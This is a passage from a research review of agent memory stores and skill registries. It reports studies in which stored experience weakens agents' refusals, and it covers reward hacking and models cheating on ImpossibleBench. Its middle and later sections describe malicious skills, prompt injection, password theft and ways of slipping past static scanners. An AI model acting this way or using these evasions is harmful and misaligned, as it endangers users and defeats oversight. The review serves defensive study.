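If supplying a text undoes the effect of filtering the training data, the obvious remedy is to filter the store as well. Suppose, for illustration, that a store holds a million entries, of which 1 in 10,000 is hazardous, and that a filter catches 95% of the hazardous entries but also flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Hazardous entries | Harmless entries |
|---|---|---|
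| In the store at the start | 100 | 999,900 |
| Blocked by the filter | 95 | 9,999 |
| Left in the store | 5 | 989,901 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the entries the filter blocks are hazardous. Harmless entries so outnumber hazardous ones that even a 1% error rate produces about 10,000 false alarms. A person who spent a minute on each blocked entry would need about 168 hours to find the 95 hazardous ones.

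A second filter could do this sorting. If it released 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the hazardous entries blocked, only about 100 harmless entries would stay blocked. But it would also release about five hazardous entries, bringing the number of hazardous entries in the store to roughly ten. O'Brien and colleagues accepted the same kind of trade-off when they used a classifier to check what their keyword list had flagged.

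Wrongly blocking an entry does more harm in an agent's store than in a training corpus. The strong filter could discard millions of harmless web documents without losing much because other documents contained much the same information, and the researchers made up the lost volume by repeating some of what was left. But there may be only one note that the tests need a running database, and if the filter blocks it, the agent has to learn this again.

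A missed entry in a store also does more harm than a missed training document. In training, each document changes the weights only slightly and competes with hundreds of millions of others. The keyword list missed about 2% of the relevant documents in tests, so some presumably got into the corpus, but they were not enough to teach the model the subject. It still did no better than guessing when the answer options were scored separately.

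A single hazardous entry left in a store can be enough to supply a harmful answer, because retrieval selects entries that match the question. Five entries among 990,000 would almost never turn up in a random sample, but when somebody asks about the hazardous subject, one of them is likely to come first, and the software places its full text in the context. Blocking the other 95 also removes entries that might have ranked above it. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found that every model it tested gave unsafe answers most often when one of the retrieved documents contained the harmful answer, and least often when the documents were irrelevant. One Qwen model ranked third for safety without retrieval and last when the harmful answer was among its documents.

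The 95% in the example may be too high. O'Brien and colleagues tested their keyword list on a mixture of scientific papers, papers that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and web documents. The mixture contained no agent memories, which can be as short as a sentence. A rule that needs two listed terms to flag a text will miss a one-sentence lesson that contains only one.

Rathi and Radford found that filtered models can still recognise the subject they were never taught. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity told medical words from other words almost as well as with an unfiltered model, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. An agent that used its own filtered model to screen entries might therefore be able to keep a whole field out of its store, but not to admit ordinary medicine while blocking the dangerous part.

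### Who can check the store

How much any of this helps depends on who runs the model. With a hosted agent, the provider keeps the weights on its own computers and users reach the model over the internet. If the provider also holds the store, it can check each entry when the agent writes it and again when the agent retrieves it, and it can rescan the whole store when a better filter becomes available. Applying a better filter to training data means training the model again.

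The provider can screen context even when the store is on the user's machine, as Claude Code's notes are, because the context has to reach the provider's computers before the model can read it. The provider sees only the few entries retrieved for one request, which makes it harder to trace where a bad entry came from, but this screening covers every store that a user might attach. Circuit breaking is also more dependable when the model runs on the provider's computers, because users can't retrain a model whose weights they don't have.

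O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model that lacks dangerous knowledge could keep that knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. A virologist's agent could then consult the database, while the same model working for an anonymous customer could not. The model's ability to use facts it is given, which the open-book test exposed as a weakness, would let the provider control access, provided that trusted users' agents don't copy what they read into a store that everyone shares.

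With an open-weight model, the user has the weights, the store and the software that connects them. A developer can ship a filter for the store, but the user can easily delete it, and the developer can't recall weights already downloaded. The filter still protects users who want it, such as a hospital worried about planted entries, but it doesn't stop someone who collects hazardous material on purpose. Filtering the training data only means that this person can't get the answers from the model alone and has to find the text, or someone else's store that contains it.

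## Memories of harmless tasks: copied mistakes and weaker refusals

An agent that only fixes bugs and fills in forms will build a store with no hazardous entries, so even a perfect topic filter would remove nothing from it. The store can still make the agent worse. Agents copy errors from their own records, and several agents that had stored only harmless work became more willing to carry out harmful requests.

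### Agents copy what they retrieve

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran three agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code that answers clinicians' questions about patient records, AgentDriver predicts the path a car should take, and the third agent identifies attacks on a network of connected devices. For each new task, the software retrieves one to four similar tasks from the store and shows the model how the agent handled them.

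The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the stored answer. The researchers call this experience-following. It helps when the stored answer is right, but the agent also tends to repeat stored errors, and the software may then save the new wrong answer as another example.

To measure the effect of these errors, the researchers ran a version of AgentDriver that retrieved the same past tasks but saw the correct path for each instead of the agent's own. The ordinary version did worse, and the gap widened during the run both when the software stored everything and when a language model chose what to store. Errors did damage even in a store that never grew. When the researchers added random errors to AgentDriver's starting records, its performance fell quickly within 500 tasks.

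### Selecting what to add

Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding entries. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of entries in brackets. The agents attempted 2,392, 2,000 and 1,200 tasks respectively.

| What the software adds | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 (100) | 40.5 (180) | 60.3 (100) |
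| Everything | 13.0 (2,411) | 32.5 (2,125) | 60.0 (1,300) |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
| Attempts that match the known answer | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |

Adding every attempt to memory gave worse results than adding none on two of the three tasks, and made no difference on the third. Adding only correct attempts more than doubled the first agent's score. This is the strongest evidence for curating memories when they are stored, because the comparison varied only which attempts were stored.

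The bottom row is also the least realistic. The researchers call it human evaluation, but they simulated the human by comparing each attempt with the known answer. A deployed agent has no such answers, and a real reviewer would make mistakes. Most developers would have to rely on a language model to judge attempts, as in the third row. On the driving task, that left the agent performing worse than when it started.

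ReasoningBank's agent, by contrast, coped well with an unreliable judge. This may be because ReasoningBank stores advice that the agent can disregard, whereas the agents here see a complete answer to a similar task and imitate it.

### Deleting by results

The same study tested two rules for deletion. One removes entries that the agent has hardly retrieved over the last 200 or 300 tasks. The other looks at what happened when the agent used an entry. It deletes entry $i$ if

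$$n_i > n \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{m=1}^{n_i}\Phi_m \le \beta$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has retrieved the entry, and $\Phi_m$ is the judge's score for the task at the $m$-th retrieval. The thresholds for the patient-records agent were $n = 5$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with known answers as the judge. If the agent has retrieved an entry for six tasks and got four of them right, the average is 0.67 and the software deletes the entry. With five right, the average is 0.83 and the entry stays.

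| Judge | Deletion | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | None | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Known answers | By results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| Known answers | By results and by use | 42.9 | 49.8 | 63.5 |
| Language model | None | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Language model | By results | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Language model | By results and by use | 29.5 | 35.6 | 53.8 |

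With known answers as the judge, deleting by results helped all three agents. Adding the rule about use cut the stores to 248, 323 and 82 entries, few enough for a person to read, and the agents did about as well as with no deletion or better. (The paper's formula would delete only entries that meet both conditions, but these stores are smaller than either rule produced alone, so the software presumably deleted entries that met either one.)

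The same rule lowered the network agent's score by more than seven points when a language model was the judge. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the judge sometimes mistook good examples for bad ones and removed them. Deleting entries therefore requires a better judge than most agents have.

Deleting entries based on their results can catch faults that nobody would notice by reading them. Many of the deleted entries resembled the new task as closely as the retained ones did, but were poor guides to the answer. However, $\Phi$ measures only whether the agent completed its task correctly, so an entry that made the agent more willing to help criminals would be kept as long as the agent still did its ordinary tasks well.

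### Harmless work, fewer refusals

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for that kind of change in SE-Agent, a programming agent they ran on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on 50 bug-fixing tasks over three rounds and stored the strategies it drew from them. The researchers then gave the model 160 requests to write malicious software, with and without the stored strategies in its context.

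The model refused 99.4% of the requests without it and 54.4% with it. The attack success rate, the share of test cases in which a system does the harmful thing being tested, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, or from one request to 33. In the remaining quarter of cases with it, the model neither refused nor produced anything that counted as a success.

They found a similar change in Qwen2.5-72B, which refused far less to begin with. After it stored experience from ordinary programming problems, its refusal rate for the malicious requests fell from 46.3% to 11.9%, and the attack success rate rose from 53.1% to 75.0%.

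The broadest evidence comes from *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models with stores built entirely from harmless tasks. In one experiment, Agent Workflow Memory extracted routines from 812 website tasks for the web tests and from 269 chores in a simulated home for the household tests. The agents then faced harmful requests that had not been used to build the stores: 100 in a browser (BrowserART), 657 in other web settings (Agent-SafetyBench) and 269 in the home (SafeAgentBench). The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, before and after the agents had a store.

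| Model | Browser | Other web settings | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
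| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The rates rose by an average of 12 points in the browser, three in the other web settings and eight in the home. All 21 results rose, which is unlikely to be chance, though a single rise of two points on 657 tasks could be. The increase for SE-Agent was much larger than these, so it should not be treated as typical.

### How quickly the change comes

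Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also followed agents that used ReasoningBank to add lessons as they worked. In the home, the researchers repeated the safety test after every 20 harmless tasks. The attack success rate rose early in the run and then levelled off. It did not return to its starting level for any of the seven models.

In the longest run, Qwen3-32B worked through more than 800 harmless web tasks, and its attack success rate in the second group of web tests rose from about 52% to just over 55%. The researchers present this as a continuing decline in safety, but the rise was uneven and amounts to roughly 20 more harmful tasks out of 657. Their results are better evidence for an early, lasting shift than for an agent that keeps getting more dangerous. A developer who tests an agent before release, while its store is empty, would miss that shift.

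In one of Shao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-72B played both a customer-service agent and its customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave the agent ten test requests after every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when its rate of unsafe answers jumped. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings.

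The timing and size of the jump are imprecise because this was a single run, and each answer to the ten test requests moves the rate by ten percentage points. The result also depends on the rating instructions, but the paper prints only those for a sales scenario, which tell the simulated customer to reward a salesperson for lying. They don't show how hard the customers in this run pushed the agent towards refunds.

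### Why records of success favour action

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attribute the change to the content of the entries. An agent that does harmless tasks learns how to find things, move them and finish the job. These tasks give it no reason to refuse, so its memory store fills only with examples of going ahead.

In one example, the user asks a household agent to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. The software retrieves three lessons: activate key components, locate objects before moving them, and break a task into steps. The agent explains why each lesson applies, then plans to do what the user asked. None of the lessons mentions fire, and nothing in them would justify a filter blocking them.

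Three annotators examined the cases where an agent acted safely without the lessons and unsafely with them. They attributed most of them to stored actions that become dangerous in a new setting, such as lighting something, or to general routines such as "open, then place". In the remaining cases, up to 17% in the browser and between 18% and 39% in the home, the lessons mainly helped the agent produce a plan in the required format.

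That last group shows that an agent can be safe because it is incompetent. Before it had a memory store, Qwen3-8B had the lowest attack success rate of any model on household tasks and the highest on browser tasks, which suggests that it often failed to write a workable household plan. Memory made such agents more capable of causing harm, but not necessarily more willing to cause it.

GPT-4o in the web tests and Qwen3-14B in the home tests both behaved less safely when the software retrieved more lessons at a time, as expected if examples of acting are the cause.

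Accurate records can also mislead an agent if the selection is skewed. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained three interactions that users had rated well and three they had rated poorly. In the medical histories, patients had liked being reassured and disliked being sent to hospital. Given one of these histories, Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to a user who reported a gunshot wound by offering reassurance and suggesting deep breathing.

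In the run that human judges also checked, unsafe answers ranged from 14 out of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the histories, no model gave any. The researchers chose the histories to favour the wrong action, so these figures show how far a skewed record can steer a model, not how often records become this skewed in practice. But every interaction could have happened. For example, most patients who are sent to hospital unnecessarily do give poor ratings.

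*The Memory Trap* (2026) describes the same problem as a loss of scope. A user tells an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, and the agent later acts without checking when the stakes are high. Another user asks for kindness, and the agent then approves incorrect work. Better models may not fix this. When they had a memory, the stronger Sonnet and Opus models cheated more on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The study covers mostly one family of models and fairly short scenarios.

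### Other explanations

A retrieved lesson makes the prompt longer, and length alone can change how a model behaves. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing the lessons and padding the instructions to the same length. In the browser, the padding changed the attack success rates of five models by at most three points, while the lessons raised them by five to 16, so length can't account for the increase. GPT-4o, for example, went from 37% to 51% with lessons and to 38% with padding.

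The wording around the lessons is harder to rule out as a cause. In the paper's printed transcripts, the agent is told to discuss whether to use each lesson "and then take action", an instruction missing from the padded prompt. Shao and colleagues' test of SE-Agent has a similar weakness. Its prompt with memory also included an instruction to learn from previous successful tasks, which may account for some of the lost refusals.

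In a further experiment, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues let agents store experience from 50 harmful tasks alongside the harmless ones. The attack success rate rose much less when that experience consisted of refusals, but kept rising when it consisted of completed harmful tasks. The lessons reached the agent in the same way each time, so their content must matter, even if their wording also has an effect.

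GPT-4o graded all of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' safety tests. Its grading could explain the change in rates only if it became harsher specifically when an agent used its memory, because a judge that was always too harsh would inflate the rates both before and after. In Shao and colleagues' tests with written histories, the human judges disagreed with the automated one on at most two of 40 answers for any model.

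Measured risk can also rise because the test changes over time. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) followed agents through a stream of emails and found that risk rose for agents with and without a memory, because the emails changed. *MemEvoBench*, a test of agents whose memories contain misleading material, has the same weakness. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues avoid it by repeating the same set of harmful tasks at each check.

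### When half-true entries mattered

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents memory stores that mix correct and misleading entries. The misleading entries are mostly accurate but leave out a warning, as when someone reports that a medicine relieved a headache and omits who should not take it, so these stores aren't strictly harmless. The agents answered 108 sets of questions on subjects like health and finance, and carried out 83 sets of office and online tasks. Each set has three rounds, and the software adds the agent's response to the store after each round.

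The researchers repeated the test without memory and with A-MEM, a published memory system that organises and revises its entries. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, in rounds one, two and three.

| Test and model | No memory | Simple store | A-MEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Qwen3-32B | 50.5, 71.7, 66.7 | 85.2, 91.7, 89.8 | 91.7, 93.5, 89.8 |
| Questions, Qwen3-Next-80B | 42.6, 61.1, 64.8 | 84.2, 80.5, 79.6 | 88.8, 86.0, 83.2 |
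| Questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3, 32.3, 21.2 | 67.0, 55.0, 55.0 | 67.5, 54.6, 56.5 |
| Tasks, Qwen3-32B | 78.3, 83.1, 89.2 | 77.1, 86.9, 89.2 | 60.2, 71.1, 72.3 |
| Tasks, Qwen3-Next-80B | 77.1, 84.3, 88.0 | 78.3, 80.7, 84.3 | 59.0, 63.9, 74.7 |

On the questions, the simple store raised the rate by 15 to 42 points, and A-MEM had a similar effect. On the tasks, the simple store made no consistent difference. Even without memory, the rate on the tasks rose by about 11 points between the first and third rounds, so the later tasks were probably harder. Xie, Guo and colleagues conclude that memory contributes significantly to unsafe behaviour. Their figures support this for the questions but not for the tasks, where agents with A-MEM were safer than agents with no memory.

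When simulated users gave biased feedback, praising risky shortcuts and criticising caution, GPT-5's rate on the questions worsened from 49% to 78% over the three rounds. Without that feedback, it ended at 59%.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently. Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, which recovered little more than a quarter of the lost refusals, and the attack success rate fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. The agent still solved 60% of a set of 50 bug-fixing tasks, compared with 46% before it had any memory, so the sentence did not measurably hurt its performance.

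Adding refusals to the store improved safety more but also made agents less useful. In Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' experiment with 50 harmful tasks, agents that had stored refusals completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they began to decline those too. In the home setting, storing a mixture of refusals and completed harmful tasks gave results between those of storing either alone, both for safety and for success on harmless tasks, though a developer would be unlikely to store such a mixture on purpose.

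Xie, Guo and colleagues gave agents a tool for correcting misleading entries before answering. On the questions with the simple store, Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round attack success rate fell from 67% to 19% with the tool, below the 27% it had with no memory. Those agents could also search the web to check a claim, so the drop wasn't due to the correction tool alone.

When the agents used A-MEM on the office and online tasks, the tool raised the attack success rate in 10 of 12 comparisons. For Qwen3-32B, the first-round rate rose from 60.2% to 73.5%. The paper says that the tool continued to improve safety with A-MEM, but this is true only of the questions. Most models also got worse at spotting misleading entries over successive rounds. When an agent curates its own memory, the entries it is supposed to correct may affect its judgement.

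Retrieving fewer lessons is another option. It could even make an agent more useful, since ReasoningBank did best with lessons from only one past task, but no experiment here measured both safety and usefulness on the same agent.

### Judging a store as a whole

A check on a single entry asks whether its text is false or dangerous. Every lesson in the candle example passes. To find the problem, a curator has to run the agent with its store on a fixed set of harmful requests and compare the result with the same model's result without one:

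$$\Delta(M) = \mathrm{ASR}(M) - \mathrm{ASR}(\varnothing)$$

$M$ is the store, $\varnothing$ is an empty store, and ASR is the attack success rate. For GPT-4o in the browser, $\Delta$ was 50 − 37 = 13 percentage points. The hazard scores of the individual entries would have summed to zero.

This kind of check requires many test tasks. In the household experiment, the agents did 269 harmless tasks, and after every 20 the researchers tested them on 269 harmful ones. That made 13 checks and about 3,500 test tasks, or 13 for every harmless task. A company could do this for one shared store but not for millions of users with a store each. It could run ten test requests on each store, but as the customer-service run showed, ten can reveal only large changes.

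A curator also can't tell from a bad result which entries to delete. Ahad and colleagues could find a planted policy by removing entries one at a time, because a single document caused the violation. But when hundreds of similar lessons each make the agent slightly more likely to act, the software retrieves the next most similar lesson in place of any the curator removes. *Remembering More, Risking More* describes a failure of this sort, in which every memory operation worked as intended but the accumulated history let an innocent request retrieve the wrong information.

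Selecting which memories to save could make the store more one-sided. A rule that keeps only completed tasks will discard refusals, and Xiong and colleagues' rule would keep a refusal only if someone had listed refusing as the correct answer. Filtering and deleting cannot add refusals that were never in the store, so a curator who wants them has to write them in and then check how many harmless requests the agent starts to refuse.

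## Public skill collections: screening skills and withdrawing them

An agent's user can install a skill that a stranger has published, and the agent will use it whenever it seems relevant. The public collections of such skills, called registries, have grown very quickly. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites one crawl of a marketplace that found 15,082 skills and another, a month later, that found 73,193. By spring 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues had counted about two million across all their sources (*SkillsBench*, 2026), though they removed duplicates only within each source. Nobody can read that many skills, so registries that screen them at all rely mostly on software.

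### What a skill contains

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the published standard, defines a skill as a folder containing at least a `SKILL.md` file. The file starts with a header that must give a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters. Instructions follow, in any format. The folder can also contain scripts, reference documents and other files such as templates.

The agent reads a skill in three stages, shown here with an invented example.

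| Part | When the agent reads it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | At startup, for every installed skill | "Fills in expense reports from receipts. Use when the user mentions expenses." |
| Instructions | When it decides to use the skill | "Read the receipts, run the script to add them up, then ask the user to approve the total." |
| Scripts and other files | When the task requires them | A program that adds up the receipts |

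This arrangement saves space in the context. A name and description take about 100 tokens, while the instructions may take 5,000. An agent with 50 skills therefore starts with about 5,000 tokens of descriptions instead of 250,000 tokens of instructions.

Anthropic, which introduced skills, puts each skill's description in the agent's standing instructions so that the model can identify when to use the skill. A misleading description can therefore cause the agent to load a skill for the wrong request. Agent Skills offers a validator, but it checks only that a skill's header is valid and follows the naming rules.

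The header can also list tools that the agent may use without asking. *Beyond Maliciousness* points out that this list is optional and need not cover everything the skill can do. A skill works with whatever files, network access and passwords the agent already has. The expense skill could include an instruction to search the user's email, and the agent could do so if its own permissions allowed it.

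### Insecure, malicious and hazardous skills

Published counts of dangerous skills lump together different problems. An insecure skill exposes its user through carelessness, for example by telling the agent to print a password on the screen. A malicious skill is designed to harm whoever installs it, often by stealing data. A hazardous-topic skill may work as described and be safe for its user, but it helps that user harm someone else, for example through fraud.

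The most widely quoted audit is a technical report from Snyk, a security company. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,984 skills that had appeared on ClawHub, the registry for the personal agent OpenClaw. They found at least one security issue in 1,467 skills (36.82%) and at least one critical issue in 534 (13.4%). They checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed that 76 were malicious. Eight of those were still available when the report came out.

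In the headline of its own announcement, Snyk (2026) describes all 1,467 as "malicious payloads" and says the study found prompt injection in 36%. Prompt injection is hidden or deceptive text that gives an agent instructions its user didn't ask for. The report itself found it in only 2.6% of ClawHub's skills. Most of the 1,467 had less serious issues, such as reading web pages that an attacker could alter.

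Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, counted malicious skills in two other registries. They collected 98,380 skills in January 2026, and pattern searches and a language model flagged 4,287 of them. The researchers ran each flagged skill in a sealed environment containing fake passwords, where 762 behaved suspiciously. They reviewed those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious.

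The only count here of skills on hazardous topics is in *HARMFULSKILLBENCH*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues. They had GPT-5.4-Mini score 98,440 skills against a list of uses that Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit or restrict. The model flagged 4,858 of them, with a higher rate on ClawHub (8.84%) than on Skills.Rest (3.49%).

| What the study counted | Source | Skills examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
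| Any security issue | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 1,467 (36.8%) |
| Confirmed malicious | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 (1.9%) |
| Confirmed malicious | Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) |
| Hazardous topic, as judged by a model | Jiang and colleagues | 98,440 | 4,858 (4.9%) |

The two rates for malicious skills differ by a factor of 12, partly because they come from different registries. Both are minimums, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues didn't have time to check every flagged skill, and Liu and colleagues never ran the 94,093 skills that passed their first search. One attacker was responsible for 54% of the 157 malicious skills, so a single attacker can also change the total considerably.

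Other companies have published much higher figures. Unit 42, a security research group, reports that Bitdefender found malicious content in about 17% of the early OpenClaw skills it analysed. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco for more than 800 malicious skills, or about 20% of ClawHub. Those figures imply that ClawHub was about the same size as when Snyk scanned it, so the companies probably differed in what they counted as malicious.

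The count of hazardous topics is also less certain than it looks. GPT-5.4-Mini flagged skills using only their names, descriptions and section headings. In a human-labelled sample, 74% of the skills it flagged were harmful, and it flagged 92% of the harmful ones. But every skill in that sample had a risk score of at least 0.5, so the 92% excludes harmful skills that the model scored below 0.5.

The study's definition of harmful is also broad. It includes skills that give financial or medical advice without human review or a notice that the advice comes from an AI. Such professional uses make up 29% of the category labels. Cyberattacks were the largest category, with 1,134 skills, while weapons development had 24. The weapons category is the closest count in the work covered here of the kind of knowledge that a developer might filter from training data, but the researchers don't say how many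 of the 24 skills contain real technical detail.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how 200 harmful skills affected six models. The average harm score was 0.27 when they made a harmful request without a skill and 0.47 when they made the same request with the skill loaded. It rose to 0.76 when they instead asked the model to plan for the skill's intended purpose. Models are apparently less likely to refuse a harmful goal when it is in an installed file than when a user states it.

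### Instructions that a code scanner misses

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) distinguishes between attacks hidden in a skill's scripts and attacks hidden in its written instructions. Many security tools look for suspicious code, such as a command that sends a password file to an unknown address. An instruction can have the same effect without containing a command, because the agent works out the command itself.

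In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) had an agent follow 39 real skills and recorded the 144 commands it ran. Only two of those commands appeared word for word in the skills' documentation. About 50 of the 144 (34.7%) had a kind of effect that none of the documentation's code examples had. The test was small and covered only one agent, and both researchers work for a company whose control system the paper presents. Still, it shows that a list of the commands in a skill may reveal little about what an agent will run.

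*SkillScreen* (2026) describes a scanner that scores only the text of `SKILL.md` and sends suspicious skills to a person. The paper acknowledges that the scanner misses behaviour found only in the scripts.

Using several scanners may not solve the problem, because their results hardly overlap. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Rivera, Appel and Paz compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, and Taneja and Weber note that 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. The scanners may be finding different problems, or many of the flags may be wrong. *After the Party* (2026) points out that the study relied on automated labels and left human checking for later, so it can't show which explanation is right.

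Malicious skills get past the scanners now in use. *MalSkills* (2026) reports that a new detector flagged 620 skills across seven registries and that reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious. Of those 400, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that say they already run security checks.

Even a perfect scan at publication would not cover instructions that a skill downloads later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook, a social site for agents, that tells the agent to check regularly for a new version and download it. Whoever controls the site could send new instructions to all 1.5 million users without changing anything the registry had scanned. About 2.9% of ClawHub's skills relied on outside material that someone could change this way.

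### Running a skill before trusting it

Some skills look harmless in both code and prose. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a skill that organises files and sends certain ones "for review". Each instruction resembles ordinary office work, but on a computer where the matching files hold passwords, the skill steals them.

Runtime Skill Audit therefore runs the skill. A language model reads the skill and works out which tools and data it might use. The model then writes a realistic request that should make the agent use them, and the software prepares an isolated environment with suitable files and fake passwords. If the skill needs a service that isn't available, such as Gmail, the software supplies an imitation that records what the skill tries to do.

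The agent carries out the request with only that skill enabled, and the software records the agent's commands, file access and network requests. A model then judges the record and counts the skill as malicious if the run exposes a harmful action, even if the agent notices and refuses. Otherwise a dangerous skill could pass because a cautious agent had run it.

Lan and Xiao tested the method on 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills and compared it with six scanners that don't run the skills. The table includes three of those scanners.

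| Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aguara | 64% | 14% |
| SkillScanner | 70% | 12% |
| SkillScanner with a language model as judge | 98% | 90% |
| Runtime Skill Audit | 88% | 8% |

In a second test, the researchers repeatedly rewrote 20 malicious skills to make them look innocent while keeping their purpose. SkillScanner caught all 20 originals but none after one round of rewriting, and Aguara caught none after two. Runtime Skill Audit still caught 19 or 20 in every round. However, the researchers chose the rewritten versions that best fooled the static scanners. An attacker who wanted to beat Runtime Skill Audit would hide the trigger instead, for instance by making the skill wait for a situation the test is unlikely to create.

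Half the skills in the main test were malicious, but very few skills in a real registry are. If the same error rates held for the 3,984 skills that Snyk scanned, and only the 76 confirmed ones were malicious, the method would catch 67 of them and flag about 313 harmless skills. Fewer than one in five of the flagged skills would be malicious. Reviewers could manage that many false alarms, but the same rates would produce nearly 8,000 among the 98,380 skills that Liu and colleagues collected.

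Lan and Xiao acknowledge that a skill may behave well in every test and still contain something harmful. Their method looks for harm done against the user's wishes. The malicious skills in their test, for example, stole data or misused accounts. A hazardous-topic skill does what its user wants, so a record of its behaviour could look entirely normal. Registries would need a separate check for such skills.

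### Skills written by people and by agents

A registry could also admit only skills that somebody has selected for quality, which might improve performance as well as safety. In SkillsBench, Li, Liu and colleagues measured the effect on performance by giving agents 87 tasks in fields such as science, finance and software, each with and without skills that people had written from their own expertise or taken from public repositories. A fixed program checked the results. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them.

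Three of the agents also attempted the tasks using skills they had written themselves. Each agent wrote the skills in one session, without solving the task, and then tried to solve it in a second session with only those skills. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Agent | No skills | Its own skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
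| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

All three agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with none. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a much smaller average loss of 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark. The size of the loss clearly depends on the set-up, but self-written skills did not help on average in either version.

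Bad advice was only part of the reason. In 10 of the 12 attempts by Codex and Gemini CLI that Li, Liu and colleagues examined, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. Claude Code sometimes used so much of the run writing skills that too little was left for the task. One skill did contain an unhedged claim about units that made the agent's answer wrong by a factor of 1,000. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept that reading of the units too, so this is a weaker example of false knowledge than it first seems.

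These agents also had to write their skills before attempting the task. The results suggest that asking a model to write down what it knows adds little to what it could already do. They don't show that everything an agent writes for itself is useless, since Voyager saved a program only after it had worked in the game.

Li, Liu and colleagues probably measured a larger gain from curated skills than most users would see, because they discarded tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and gave their agents a small set of relevant skills. Users of a public registry have to find relevant skills themselves. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), the benefit fell substantially when agents had to decide which curated skills to load, and fell again when the curated skills appeared alongside unrelated ones from a collection of 34,000.

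Curated skills helped most in natural science, where they raised success by 28.8 points, compared with 11.6 in software engineering. Li, Liu and colleagues think this is because training data contains less of the specialised procedure that scientific tasks require. If they are right, skills, like ShareMem's shared experience, help most where the agent knows least. That could include gaps a developer left on purpose by filtering training data. SkillsBench didn't compare models trained with and without such filtering, so it doesn't show how fully a skill would fill those gaps.

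Skills of standard length raised success by 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive ones raised it by only 0.7. A registry that required short skills would therefore lose little, and its reviewers would have much less to check.

### Withdrawing a published skill

Screening will always miss some harmful skills, so a registry also needs a way to withdraw them. After Liu and colleagues reported the 157 malicious skills they found, the registries removed all of them. But those registries mostly list skills stored in public code repositories, and removing a listing doesn't delete the original. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also saw attackers republish the same skill under another name or account.

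Installed copies of a skill are harder to withdraw. *Beyond Maliciousness* explains that installing a skill means copying its folder to the place where the agent looks for skills. That copy keeps working after the registry deletes its own. None of these studies measured how many copies remained in use after a removal.

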